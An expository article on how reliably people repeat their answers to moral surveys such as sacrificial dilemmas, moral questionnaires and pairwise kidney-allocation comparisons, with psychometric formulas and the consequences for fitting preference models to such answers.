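# Test-retest reliability and order effects in surveys of moral preference, and what they mean for methods that learn values from survey answers

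## Moral surveys and what it means for them to be reliable

Surveys of moral preference ask people what someone ought to do in a described situation, or which of two people has the stronger claim to receive help. Psychologists use the answers to study moral judgement, and computer scientists use them to build models that predict what a person or a population would choose. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers or scores agree when they take the same survey twice. An order effect is a difference in answers caused only by the sequence or position of the survey's material. Both matter for judging how much an answer reveals about the person who gave it.

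Suppose a survey respondent is asked which of two patients should get the only available kidney. On Monday she chooses patient A. On Thursday she reads the same two descriptions and chooses patient B, although she has learned nothing new about either patient and nobody has argued with her in between. A researcher who surveyed her on only one of those days would record that day's choice as her preference and have no reason to doubt it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) give a similar case, in which a doctor puts equity before efficiency one day and reverses the order the next. They point out that a health planner could not say which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either.

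Most moral surveys cannot detect such a reversal because each respondent takes the survey only once, which leaves no later answer to compare with the first. A larger sample does not help, because each person still answers only once. Reversals matter more for moral judgements than for restaurant orders. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) note in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that people expect moral judgements to stay the same unless there is a reason to change them, and that they criticise someone who condemns capital punishment one day and accepts it the next. Most philosophers would, however, welcome a change of answer that follows a good argument.

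### Three common formats

The oldest format in wide use is the sacrificial dilemma, which asks whether someone should cause one death to prevent several. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had respondents rate six such scenarios on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The wording varies across the field. In *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?*, Laakasuo and Sundvall (2016) used twelve dilemmas, including one in which the respondent must push a bystander off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and asked how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7. They add that most earlier studies asked for a yes or no answer.

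Other surveys ask how much people agree with general moral statements instead of presenting scenarios. The most influential recent example is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A statement about authority, for example, might be that children should learn to respect their elders. The researcher combines a person's answers on each of these concerns into a score, so the result is a position on a scale rather than a judgment about a particular case.

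The format that matters most for computational work is the pairwise comparison, in which respondents read about the features of two options and say which should be chosen. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) described fictional patients by age, drinking before diagnosis and general health. In one question, respondents had to give a kidney to either a 30-year-old who had five alcoholic drinks a day or a 70-year-old who had one a month, both without other major health problems. Researchers can make such questions as easy or as hard as they like. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), each participant first named the features that ought to count. The interviewer then built a comparison from two of them, with one feature favouring the first patient, the other favouring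 the second, and everything else the same.

What counts as a changed answer depends on the format. A respondent who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale has changed her rating but stayed on the same side of the midpoint. On a questionnaire, she can raise her rating of one statement, lower her rating of another, and end with the same score. In a pairwise comparison with two possible answers, every change is a reversal. The formats also present different kinds of choice. Boerstler and colleagues stress that a sacrificial dilemma is a choice between acting and not acting, whereas both options in a kidney comparison are actions, and they cite brain-imaging work in which the two kinds of choice involved different cognitive processes. Evidence about how stable answers are in one format is therefore only indirect evidence about their stability in another.

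### Reliability, validity and agreement

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, reliability means the consistency of scores when the measurement is repeated. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, which evidence and theory must support. A respondent who always gives the kidney to whichever patient appears at the top of the screen will repeat her answers perfectly if the layout is the same on both days, but her answers will contain no information about how she thinks kidneys should be allocated. High reliability therefore doesn't establish validity, though low reliability limits it, because a score that changes at random from day to day cannot measure anything lasting.

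Agreement between people is different from each person's consistency over time. If a hundred respondents repeatedly answer the same kidney comparison, and fifty always choose A while fifty always choose B, the group is as divided as it could be, but every member is perfectly consistent. If instead twenty people switch from A to B between Monday and Thursday while another twenty switch from B to A, the split is still fifty-fifty on both days, though forty people have reversed their answers. A percentage can therefore stay steady across repeated opinion polls even when many people change their minds. Boerstler and colleagues remark that researchers who gather judgements from crowds have well-established statistics for consistency between raters, but have paid little attention to the consistency of individual raters.

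Many papers that report a single session do nevertheless report a "reliability", and this is usually Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. It reflects how strongly the answers to the different questions of one scale go together. If the answers to all $k$ questions vary equally and the average correlation between two of them is $\bar r$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

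Twelve questions with an average correlation of 0.40 give an alpha of 0.89. Laakasuo and Sundvall reported alphas between 0.89 and 0.92 for their twelve dilemmas, each from one sitting, which is good by the usual standards. In their survey, this means that people who accept one sacrifice tend to accept the others. But a long survey can have a high alpha even when its questions are weakly correlated. A hundred questions with an average correlation of 0.05 give an alpha of 0.84.

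Alpha does not measure whether the same people would give the same answers next week. A respondent in a hard-headed mood on Monday may accept all twelve sacrifices, and her mood will make her answers look more coherent. On Thursday she may reject most of them just as coherently, and alpha would be high on both days. Alpha can also be low even when people repeat every answer faithfully, if the scale's questions are about different things.

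*Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) found both patterns in a personality questionnaire that 416 people completed twice, about 13 days apart. The four questions on unconventionality had an alpha of 0.54 and a retest correlation of 0.78, while the four on sincerity had an alpha of 0.83 and a retest correlation of 0.75. To see which statistic says more about a scale's quality, the study compared both with how closely people's descriptions of themselves match their acquaintances' descriptions of them. Across the 25 short scales, those with higher retest correlations tended to show closer agreement (a rank correlation of 0.69), but those with higher alphas in the same sample did not (−0.07). The agreement figures came from an earlier study with other participants. Alphas from that earlier study were more closely related to agreement, though much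 of the relationship disappeared once Henry and colleagues allowed for the retest correlations. Alpha can also be much lower than the retest figure in questionnaires about ethics. In *German validation of three ethics questionnaires*, a scale for consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide what is right, had an alpha of only 0.48 but a retest coefficient of 0.76.

By a well-known theorem, alpha is a lower bound on reliability if the errors in the separate answers are uncorrelated, a condition that *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* sets out. A mood that pushes all of one day's answers in the same direction, as in the example of the hard-headed Monday, breaks that condition, so alpha can overstate reliability.

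### The classical model of measurement

The word "error" has a precise meaning here. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, splits each observed score $x$ into two parts:

$$x = \tau + \varepsilon$$

The true score $\tau$ is the average a person would obtain over infinitely many independent repetitions of the same measurement, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the difference between today's score and that average. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* makes explicit that this definition is operational and chosen for convenience. The name "true" is therefore misleading, because the true score need not be a correct moral view or even a deeply held one. This is clearest in a pairwise comparison where researchers code the choice of A as 1 and the choice of B as 0. Someone who would choose A six times in ten has a true score of 0.6, which she can never give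 as an answer. The theory also allows the size of the error to differ from person to person, so a single average for the whole sample may not show that some people never waver and others waver constantly.

Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate this ratio. The direct way is to give the same people the same survey twice and correlate the two sets of scores. According to Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, this test-retest correlation equals the reliability if each person's true score does not change and the errors on the two occasions are independent. If true scores change, the correlation equals the instrument's reliability multiplied by the stability of what it measures.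 An instrument with a reliability of 0.90 applied to a trait with a stability of 0.80 will show a retest correlation of 0.72. If instead the errors are linked, for example because respondents remember their first answers and repeat them, the correlation overstates the reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, stable true scores and a correlation of 0.50 between the errors, Groh's formula gives a retest correlation of 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.80.

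A retest correlation of 0.72 might come from a mediocre survey of people whose preferences are stable, or from an excellent survey of people whose preferences change. Researchers usually try to control for this through the interval between sessions. Henry and colleagues regard about two weeks as a fair compromise, because it is long enough for people to forget their answers and too short for their preferences to change much. The second assumption is questionable for moral preferences, since a single conversation can change someone's mind.

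The correlation would still be 1 if every respondent became exactly one point more permissive by the second survey, because it measures people's answers relative to one another, not the level of those answers. It also depends on how much respondents differ. When nearly everyone gives a scenario the same rating, true scores vary little, and a few stray answers can lower the correlation even though almost nobody has changed sides. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted a second way of counting changes partly because they found it hard to say what a given correlation implies about whether to trust a moral judgement.

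For a single person's score the more useful quantity is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the true score behind it. The textbook formula, which *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* repeats, is

$$\mathrm{SEM} = \mathrm{SD}_x\,\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}}$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_x$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Suppose that average ratings on a set of dilemmas have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the seven-point scale and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error is then 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 points. A respondent with a true score of exactly 4, the midpoint, would on roughly 95 occasions in a hundred score somewhere between 2.8 and 5.2. She could look like a mild supporter of sacrifice in one session and a mild opponent in the next without any change in her outlook.

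Unreliable scores also distort what researchers conclude about the relation between two things. Random error in either measure pulls an observed correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Charles Spearman's formula, now more than a century old, states by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 and an observed correlation of 0.50. The square root of 0.80 × 0.70 is about 0.75, and dividing 0.50 by 0.75 gives a correlation of 0.67 between the true scores. If a moral psychologist used measures of this quality to correlate dilemma scores with, for example, charitable giving, she would understate the correlation by a quarter. Even if the true scores were perfectly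 correlated, the correlation in her data would be at most about 0.75.

Dividing by the square root is a poor remedy in practice. In a simulation reported in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The correction also needs a measure of reliability that matches the source of error. A researcher who uses Cronbach's alpha when the error comes from day-to-day change will correct for the wrong source of error.

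Textbooks commonly set the minimum reliability at 0.70, and Groh gives the customary labels of "acceptable" from 0.70, "good" from 0.80 and "excellent" from 0.90. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that the 0.70 threshold is only a convention. It may also have done some harm. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* examined three very large collections of published alphas and found more values of exactly 0.70 than legitimate practice can explain, which suggests that researchers adjust scales until they pass or don't publish the ones that fail. A sounder principle is to require more precision as the stakes rise and as a decision becomes harder to undo. A survey that helps decide who receives a kidney would then need much more precision than one that sorts undergraduates into groups for an experiment.

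### From answers to a model that chooses

Computational elicitation means fitting a statistical model to people's answers so that the model can predict or stand in for their moral choices. Freedman and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors can in effect swap donors. An algorithm looks for the matching that yields the most transplants. Several matchings often tie, and Freedman and colleagues wanted to break the ties according to people's moral views.

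In the first stage, 100 people said which attributes of a patient ought to count and which ought not. The three most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. With two values for each attribute (30 or 70 years old, rare or frequent drinking, healthy or with skin cancer in remission), there are eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people then judged each pair once, in random order, which produced 8,092 choices. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94.0% of its comparisons, and the old, frequently drinking patient with cancer in remission won 6.4%.

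To turn the choices into scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable, but these may not reproduce every percentage exactly. In an illustration from Freedman and colleagues, respondents prefer patient a to b 63% of the time, a to c 72% and b to c 58%. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so with three patients there are two free numbers to match three percentages. The best strengths (1.00, 0.57 and 0.40) give 64%, 71% and 59%. In the real data, the top profile received a strength of 1.00 and the runner-up, the same patient with skin cancer in remission, received 0.24, which implies that the top profile would be chosen over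 the runner-up about 81% of the time.

Finally, Freedman and colleagues used the strengths as tie-breakers in the matching algorithm and ran it on a simulated exchange. The algorithm matched the most favoured patients nearly twice as often as the least favoured. When they replaced the fitted strengths with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results hardly changed, so in this application they depended mainly on the ranking rather than the exact numbers. They present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights on real patients.

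Eight profiles are few enough to score one by one. With more features there are too many, and the usual solution is to give each feature a weight and compute the strength of a patient from the weights. Boerstler and colleagues did this separately for every respondent. The weighted sum of a patient's features, under the weights fitted to one respondent, is that patient's priority score $s$. If the strength $p$ in the formula above is $e^{s}$, the model becomes

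$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

so that only the difference between the two priority scores matters. The weights in the following example are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | +0.08 per year | 25 years: 2.0 | 10 years: 0.8 |
| Child dependents | +0.6 per child | none: 0 | one: 0.6 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | −0.2 per drink | two: −0.4 | one: −0.2 |
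| Priority score | | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The difference is 0.4, so the predicted probability that this respondent gives the kidney to A is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. If B had no child, the difference would be 1.0 and the probability 73%. If one patient had 25 years to gain, two children and no drinking, and the other had 10 years to gain, no children and four drinks a day, the difference would be 3.2 and the probability of choosing the first would be 96%. When the two priority scores are equal, the probability is exactly one half, and these comparisons make up the respondent's decision boundary.

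Researchers build the model to predict a respondent's answers to questions they were never asked, which it can do once the weights exist. In the simpler of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues described patients by four features with three values each, giving 81 possible patients and 6,561 ordered pairs. A participant saw 60 of these pairs in a session, and the model predicts the answers for the rest. Anything accidental in the 60 answers affects the weights and therefore those predictions.

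The 60% in the example can mean two things. For one person, it means that she would choose A about six times in ten, much like the respondent who changed her answer between Monday and Thursday. For a population, it means that 60 people in a hundred would choose A, and each of them might do so every time. Freedman and colleagues fitted the second kind of model. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), which builds on their data, notes that they estimated one set of scores from everybody's pooled comparisons. If the survey is given only once, its data fit a population of people with firm but differing preferences exactly as well as a population of people who all waver.

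Fitting a separate model to each respondent removes the disagreement between people but leaves a similar ambiguity. A respondent's answers may depart from the weighted sum because her preferences waver, or because she follows a strict rule that a weighted sum cannot express, such as counting children only when both patients stand to gain at least ten years. The fitted model will treat these departures as chance in either case.

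Models of this type have several actual or proposed uses. Researchers on autonomous vehicles have asked large numbers of people whom a car should protect in an unavoidable collision, and have studied how to combine the answers into a policy. Kidney exchange is a medical example, and researchers have proposed similar methods for rationing care in a pandemic. The largest application by volume is in language models, where developers ask people which of two replies is better, commonly fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, and train the system to produce replies that score well. Boerstler and colleagues report that researchers eliciting moral preferences almost always question each participant only once.

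## How well dilemma ratings and moral questionnaires repeat

A few psychologists have asked the same people the same moral questions twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found only one earlier study that directly addressed whether people stand by their judgements of sacrificial dilemmas, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* by Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017). In its first experiment, 122 adults answered yes or no to whether the sacrifice in each of five dilemmas was morally appropriate, then judged the same five again at least eight days later. Each person's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, and Helzer and colleagues concluded that people's aggregated judgements were "highly consistent".

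Like a questionnaire score, this kind of average can stay the same while the individual answers change. Someone who accepts only the first two of five sacrifices in one session and only the last two in the next has reversed four answers, but her average is 0.4 both times. The correlation of 0.66 therefore does not measure how often people changed their verdict on a particular case.

### Six dilemmas, a week apart

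Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared the answers one dilemma at a time. They asked 461 people from Prolific, an online pool of paid survey participants, to rate six dilemmas on the seven-point scale described earlier, and asked them again six to eight days later. Rehren's master's thesis from the same project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), gives the full wording of the dilemmas. In four of them, one person dies so that five others live. In Expedition and Baby, the victim belongs to the threatened group and would die in any case.

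| Dilemma | The proposed act | Retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Ratings that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Push a switch that sends poisonous gas to a room with one worker instead of five | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
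| Transplant | Cut a patient's artery during surgery so that five others can have his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that a guard will let the others escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother one's own crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| All six | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of all ratings changed within a week, by an average of 1.93 points. Of all ratings, 14% reversed, meaning that they crossed the midpoint, "Neither". The average reversal covered 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most of these respondents made more than a small shift across the midpoint. Another 6% of ratings moved off the midpoint and 5% moved onto it. Altogether, respondents changed their recommendation in about a quarter of the ratings and changed only its strength in roughly another quarter.

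Only 45% of the changes in strength were towards the ends of the scale, about what we would expect if the direction were random. If people had simply become surer of themselves, most of the changes would have been in that direction.

Each respondent saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so an order effect cannot account for the changes. To screen out inattentive respondents, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong included a passage that read like another dilemma but ended by telling the respondent which answer to select, and they excluded everyone who selected a different one. After these exclusions and some dropouts, 288 respondents remained, 95% of them British.

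Memory of the first session would have had the opposite effect, raising the correlation. The researchers renamed the characters in the second session to make recognition less likely, but a story about a shark and a pier is not easy to forget in a week. Without that memory, respondents might have changed their answers more often.

In the sample, 46% of people reversed none of their six ratings, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two, and 5% reversed three or four. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma, at the rate in the table, and reversals on different dilemmas had been independent, 41% of people would have reversed none and 19% would have reversed at least two. The observed shares were slightly higher, at 46% and 21%. Some people were therefore a little more changeable than others, but a small group of careless or indecisive respondents cannot have produced most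 of the reversals. When smaller changes are counted too, only 5% of people gave all six dilemmas exactly the same rating twice.

### What a correlation of 0.66 allows

A reliability of 0.66 is slightly below the usual threshold of 0.70, but its 95% confidence interval (0.58 to 0.72) includes that threshold, so a psychologist might reasonably call it fair. On an average dilemma, though, about one person in seven recommended the sacrifice in one week and opposed it in the other.

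A correlation and a reversal rate measure different things about the same answers. In a correlation, a move from 1 to 3 counts as much as a move from 3 to 5, but only the second crosses the midpoint and counts as a reversal. The reversal rate depends heavily on how many people start near the midpoint.

An idealised case shows how far the two can separate. Suppose that people's ratings follow a bell curve on a continuous scale with no neutral answer, that the curve is the same in both sessions, and that ratings in the two sessions correlate at $r$. If the average rating is exactly at the midpoint, the share of people whose two ratings fall on opposite sides is

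$$P(\text{opposite sides}) = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

If the average is at the midpoint, 27% of people would change sides with $r$ = 0.66, 25% with $r$ = 0.70, the conventional minimum, and 14% even with $r$ = 0.90, which is customarily labelled excellent. The same correlation gives a lower percentage when the average is further from the midpoint. With $r$ = 0.66, 16% would change sides if the average were one standard deviation away, and 8% if it were one and a half.

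Real ratings do not follow a bell curve, but correlations and reversal rates diverge in the table too. Transplant had a lower correlation than Expedition (0.61 against 0.66) but half as many reversals (8% against 16%). Seven people in ten gave Transplant the same rating twice, which suggests that most of them had settled on one end of the scale. The few who reversed moved by 4.55 points on average, compared with 3.22 in Expedition. With the other ratings bunched together, a few changes that large are enough to lower the correlation. Transplant therefore ranks among the less stable of the six dilemmas by correlation, even though it had the fewest reversals.

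Reversal rates can mislead too, so judging stability requires both the reversal rate and the retest correlation. If nobody had a lasting opinion on a dilemma, and every respondent had a 5% chance of approving the sacrifice on each occasion, 9.5% would give opposite answers on two occasions (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). That low figure would look like evidence of firm convictions, but it would come entirely from the lopsided split, and the retest correlation would be zero. In Transplant the correlation of 0.61 rules this out, because people who gave unusual ratings in the first week tended to give them again in the second.

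The test-retest correlation matters more when researchers want to relate dilemma ratings to something else, such as charitable giving, because it shows how well the ratings preserve differences between people and how much attenuation to expect. The reversal rate matters more when they treat an answer as a person's view of what should be done in that case, or when they learn from pairwise comparisons, where every change is a reversal.

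The distinction between agreement and reliability is well established in health measurement, but less so in moral psychology. Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *To kill or not to kill*, reviewed 20 studies that developed or validated measures of life-and-death moral decisions. They graded them with a checklist designed for health questionnaires that lists agreement between repeated scores separately from reliability. They judged two of the measures psychometrically sound, the Defining Issues Test and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, but thought both too narrow to serve as a gold standard.

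### Questionnaires and model scores

Most retest figures in moral psychology come from researchers checking a new instrument. They usually report correlations but not how often people reversed their answers. The table below compares several instruments. Where an instrument has several scores, the correlations are in the same order as the scores in the second column.

| Instrument | What it scores | People | Interval | Retest correlation |
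|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Judgment Interview | Level of moral reasoning | not stated | not stated | 0.44 |
| Sociomoral Reflection Measure, short form | Level of moral reasoning | not stated | not stated | 0.72 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Graham and colleagues | Harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | 123 students | 37 days on average | 0.71, 0.68, 0.69, 0.71, 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Curry and colleagues | The same five | 137 adults | 1 month | 0.51, 0.46, 0.62, 0.59, 0.75 |
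| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | Family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness, property | The same 137 adults | 1 month | 0.87, 0.74, 0.71, 0.78, 0.71, 0.66, 0.71 |
| Moral Expansiveness Scale, short form | Breadth of moral concern | 307 American online workers | 5 weeks | 0.61 |
| CNI model | Sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, preference for inaction | American online workers | 1 month | 0.81, 0.84, 0.41 |

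The Moral Judgment Interview and the Sociomoral Reflection Measure belong to the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral reasoning develops in stages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong quote one test-retest figure for each, without giving the sample or the time between tests, so we can't attribute the gap between 0.44 and 0.72 to the instruments.

Graham and colleagues gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to students with an average age of 20, and Curry and colleagues gave it to adults with an average age of 53. The intervals between test and retest were about the same, but the correlation for fairness was 0.68 among the students and 0.46 among the older adults. In both samples, fairness had the lowest retest correlation and purity the highest. A retest correlation therefore depends on the group tested as well as the instrument, and a researcher who applies the published figure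 to her own sample may be very wrong.

Curry and colleagues also gave the same adults a questionnaire that the team had based on the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Respondents judge, for example, whether people should be willing to do anything to help a member of their family. Over a month, its seven scores had retest correlations between 0.66 and 0.87, clearly higher than those for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This comparison is more informative than most in the table because the people and the interval were the same for both questionnaires. The low figures for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire therefore can't simply mean that these 137 adults had unsettled moral views.

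Longer intervals do not always bring lower correlations. Rehren reanalysed data from Hatemi and colleagues, who gave 127 people the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. For each question that asks for a judgement on a moral statement, he correlated the answers between sessions, then averaged the correlations within each foundation. The averages ranged from 0.68 to 0.73 over the first two and a half years and from 0.73 to 0.83 over the following year. Single answers in this panel repeated better over years than most of the foundation scores in Curry's sample did over a month. Differences between samples and procedures can evidently affect the correlations more than a large difference in time does.

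The Moral Expansiveness Scale measures how widely people extend moral concern. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) presents a short version in which respondents place ten entities, including a family member, a murderer, a dolphin and an apple tree, in one of four zones, from an inner circle that deserves the highest concern (3 points) to the area outside the moral boundary (0 points). Total scores from two sittings five weeks apart correlated at 0.61. Crimston and colleagues called this moderate and suggested that judgements about who deserves moral concern may depend partly on context.

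### Three scores from one set of dilemmas

The CNI model's scores are estimates from a statistical model meant to separate the reasons behind people's answers. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, someone may oppose the sacrifice because they care about the rule against killing, care little about the number of lives saved, or prefer to leave things alone. A single answer cannot distinguish these reasons, so the model uses four versions of each dilemma, which vary whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or demands it. In one example, a hospital director must decide whether to give an infected student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes stomach cramps in another. In the other two versions, the director must decide whether to take her out of quarantine for treatment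 that would save her life but risk spreading the virus.

The model treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. The respondent chooses the option with the better consequences with probability $C$. If not, she follows the norm with probability $N$. If she does neither, she chooses inaction with probability $I$ and action otherwise. A computer finds the values of $C$, $N$ and $I$ that best reproduce her answers across the four versions. The original set contains six dilemmas, or 24 scenarios, and a later set has twice as many.

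Gawronski and Ng's *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews research on the model and reports retest figures from a longitudinal study by Luke and Gawronski. Over one month, sensitivity to consequences correlated at 0.81 and sensitivity to norms at 0.84, among the highest values in the table. The preference for inaction ($I$) correlated at only 0.41. Gawronski and Ng attribute this partly to poor internal consistency, since Cronbach's alpha for $I$ was 0.53 in one session and 0.37 in the other.

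$I$ might be hard to measure partly because, in the model, it affects only the answers that neither consequences nor norms have settled. Their share is $(1-C)(1-N)$, which would be 28% if $C$ were 0.3 and $N$ were 0.6. The estimate of $I$ would then rest on much less information than one would expect from the number of scenarios.

Correcting for noise gives a doubtful estimate of how stable the preference for inaction is. Spearman's correction, with the two alphas as reliabilities, raises its retest correlation from 0.41 to 0.93, which would make it a very stable trait that the scenarios measure badly. But the same correction raises the correlation for consequences from 0.81 to 1.14, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Alpha must therefore underestimate reliability for at least the consequences score, and it may do the same for inaction. A longer set of scenarios would be a better way to estimate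 the preference's stability.

### Are dilemmas unusually unstable?

Rehren found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as judgements about general moral statements. He had expected judgements about dilemmas, which are built to set one moral concern against another, to change more. The average correlation for dilemmas fell in the middle of the range for questionnaires, and 14% of dilemma judgements reversed. For statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 10% to 15% of judgements reversed over one year and 13% to 20% over two and a half years, depending on the foundation.

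The different intervals make this weaker evidence than it seems. The dilemma ratings were repeated after a week and the statements after two and a half years, so similar reversal rates suggest that dilemma judgements may be less stable. The difference in scales also supports this suspicion. On the dilemma scale a rating must move at least two points to cross the midpoint, from 3 to 5, whereas in Rehren's analysis of the questionnaire a one-point change could count as a reversal, which raises the rate for statements. Rehren acknowledges that shorter intervals might have produced fewer changes in the questionnaire data, but he doubts it because the one-month correlations from other samples were no higher. Settling the question would require giving the same people both kinds of material over the same interval, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend.

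Research on attitudes gives some reason to expect moral opinions to last. People's attitudes towards matters such as gun control or same-sex marriage tend to be steadier over days and weeks when they see those attitudes as grounded in their moral convictions. The difference is modest and varies by topic, and it depends on how the individual regards the attitude, not on whether the topic is usually considered a moral one. This finding may not carry over to dilemmas, because people who read about the shark and the pier probably have to form an opinion on the spot rather than report one they already hold.

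### Why averages repeat better than single answers

Averaging over several questions usually raises the retest correlation, because the accidents that push one answer up and another down partly cancel. How much it helps depends on how far the questions have something in common. Let $r_1$ be the retest correlation of a single answer and $\bar r$ the average correlation between answers to different questions. If all questions behave alike and nothing affects a whole session at once, the average of $k$ answers has the retest correlation

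$$R_k = \frac{r_1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

If $r_1$ is 0.66, the typical value for a single dilemma, and $\bar r$ is 0.40, an average of six dilemmas has a retest correlation of 0.89, and an average of twelve has 0.94. If $\bar r$ is only 0.20, the average of six has a retest correlation of 0.83. If $\bar r$ is zero, meaning the dilemmas have nothing in common, the correlation stays at 0.66 however many are averaged, because averaging reduces the lasting differences between people as fast as it reduces the chance variation in their answers.

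Averaging also does not remove influences that push all of a session's answers in the same direction. The short form of the Moral Expansiveness Scale may be an example. Its ten answers had an alpha of 0.84 in the pilot sample of 143 people, so random errors in single answers should account for only a modest part of the variation in the total. In the later sample, totals five weeks apart correlated at only 0.61. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something affecting all ten answers changed between sessions. This could have been a passing frame of mind or a real change in how widely people extended their concern, and two sessions are not enough to tell which.

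The 0.66 from Helzer and colleagues is for an average of five dilemmas, while the 0.66 from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who described their result as a replication, is the typical correlation for one. An average ought to correlate more highly than a single answer. By the formula, if $\bar r$ was 0.20 among the five dilemmas, an average that correlates at 0.66 implies only about 0.39 for a single answer. If $\bar r$ was 0.10, it implies 0.52. The yes-or-no format may explain part of the shortfall, since it discards the difference between a confident yes and a hesitant one. A shared influence on each session's answers would also explain it. In either case, the matching numbers do not show that the two groups of people were equally stable.

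### Sorting people by their answers

Helzer and colleagues asked whether people differ lastingly in how utilitarian they are, meaning how readily they accept a harm that produces a better total outcome. Besides the retest, they ran two larger studies, with 130 and 327 participants, in which each person made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to affect how often people accept sacrifices. People largely kept their relative positions, and the aggregated decisions were close to perfectly consistent. These studies tested changes of context more than the passage of time, so they are not evidence for a higher week-to-week figure. They do support the conclusion that some people are more inclined to accept sacrifices than others, and that this difference can be detected with enough answers.

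Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong were concerned with a more demanding use of the same dilemmas: some researchers have treated a participant's answer to a single dilemma as a measure of whether that person is a utilitarian. At a reversal rate of 14%, about one participant in seven would get one label this week and the opposite label the next, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider too much error. For three of the six dilemmas (Shark, Gas and Transplant), the entire 95% confidence interval of the retest correlation is below 0.70.

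The two positions are compatible, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest when they say that distorting influences on single judgements probably average out over several. But adding questions improves the reliability of a score faster than that of a label based on the score. In the bell-curve example, if a researcher splits people into two groups at the average score on one dilemma with a retest correlation of 0.66, 27% of them will change groups the second time. With an average of six dilemmas and a correlation of 0.89, 15% will still change groups, because many people score close to the dividing line and a small shift moves them across it. A researcher who keeps the scores instead of grouping people avoids this added unreliability.

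Philosophers disagree about whether this much error is a problem. Rehren cites Joanna Demaree-Cotton, who wrote in a discussion of framing effects that she might accept one moral judgement in five being wrong. He replies that moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even wars, and that scientists would not tolerate such an error rate even when much less is at stake. He compares moral judgements to a box of a hundred thermometers, twenty of them faulty. A person who draws one at random has no good reason to trust its reading without some independent check.

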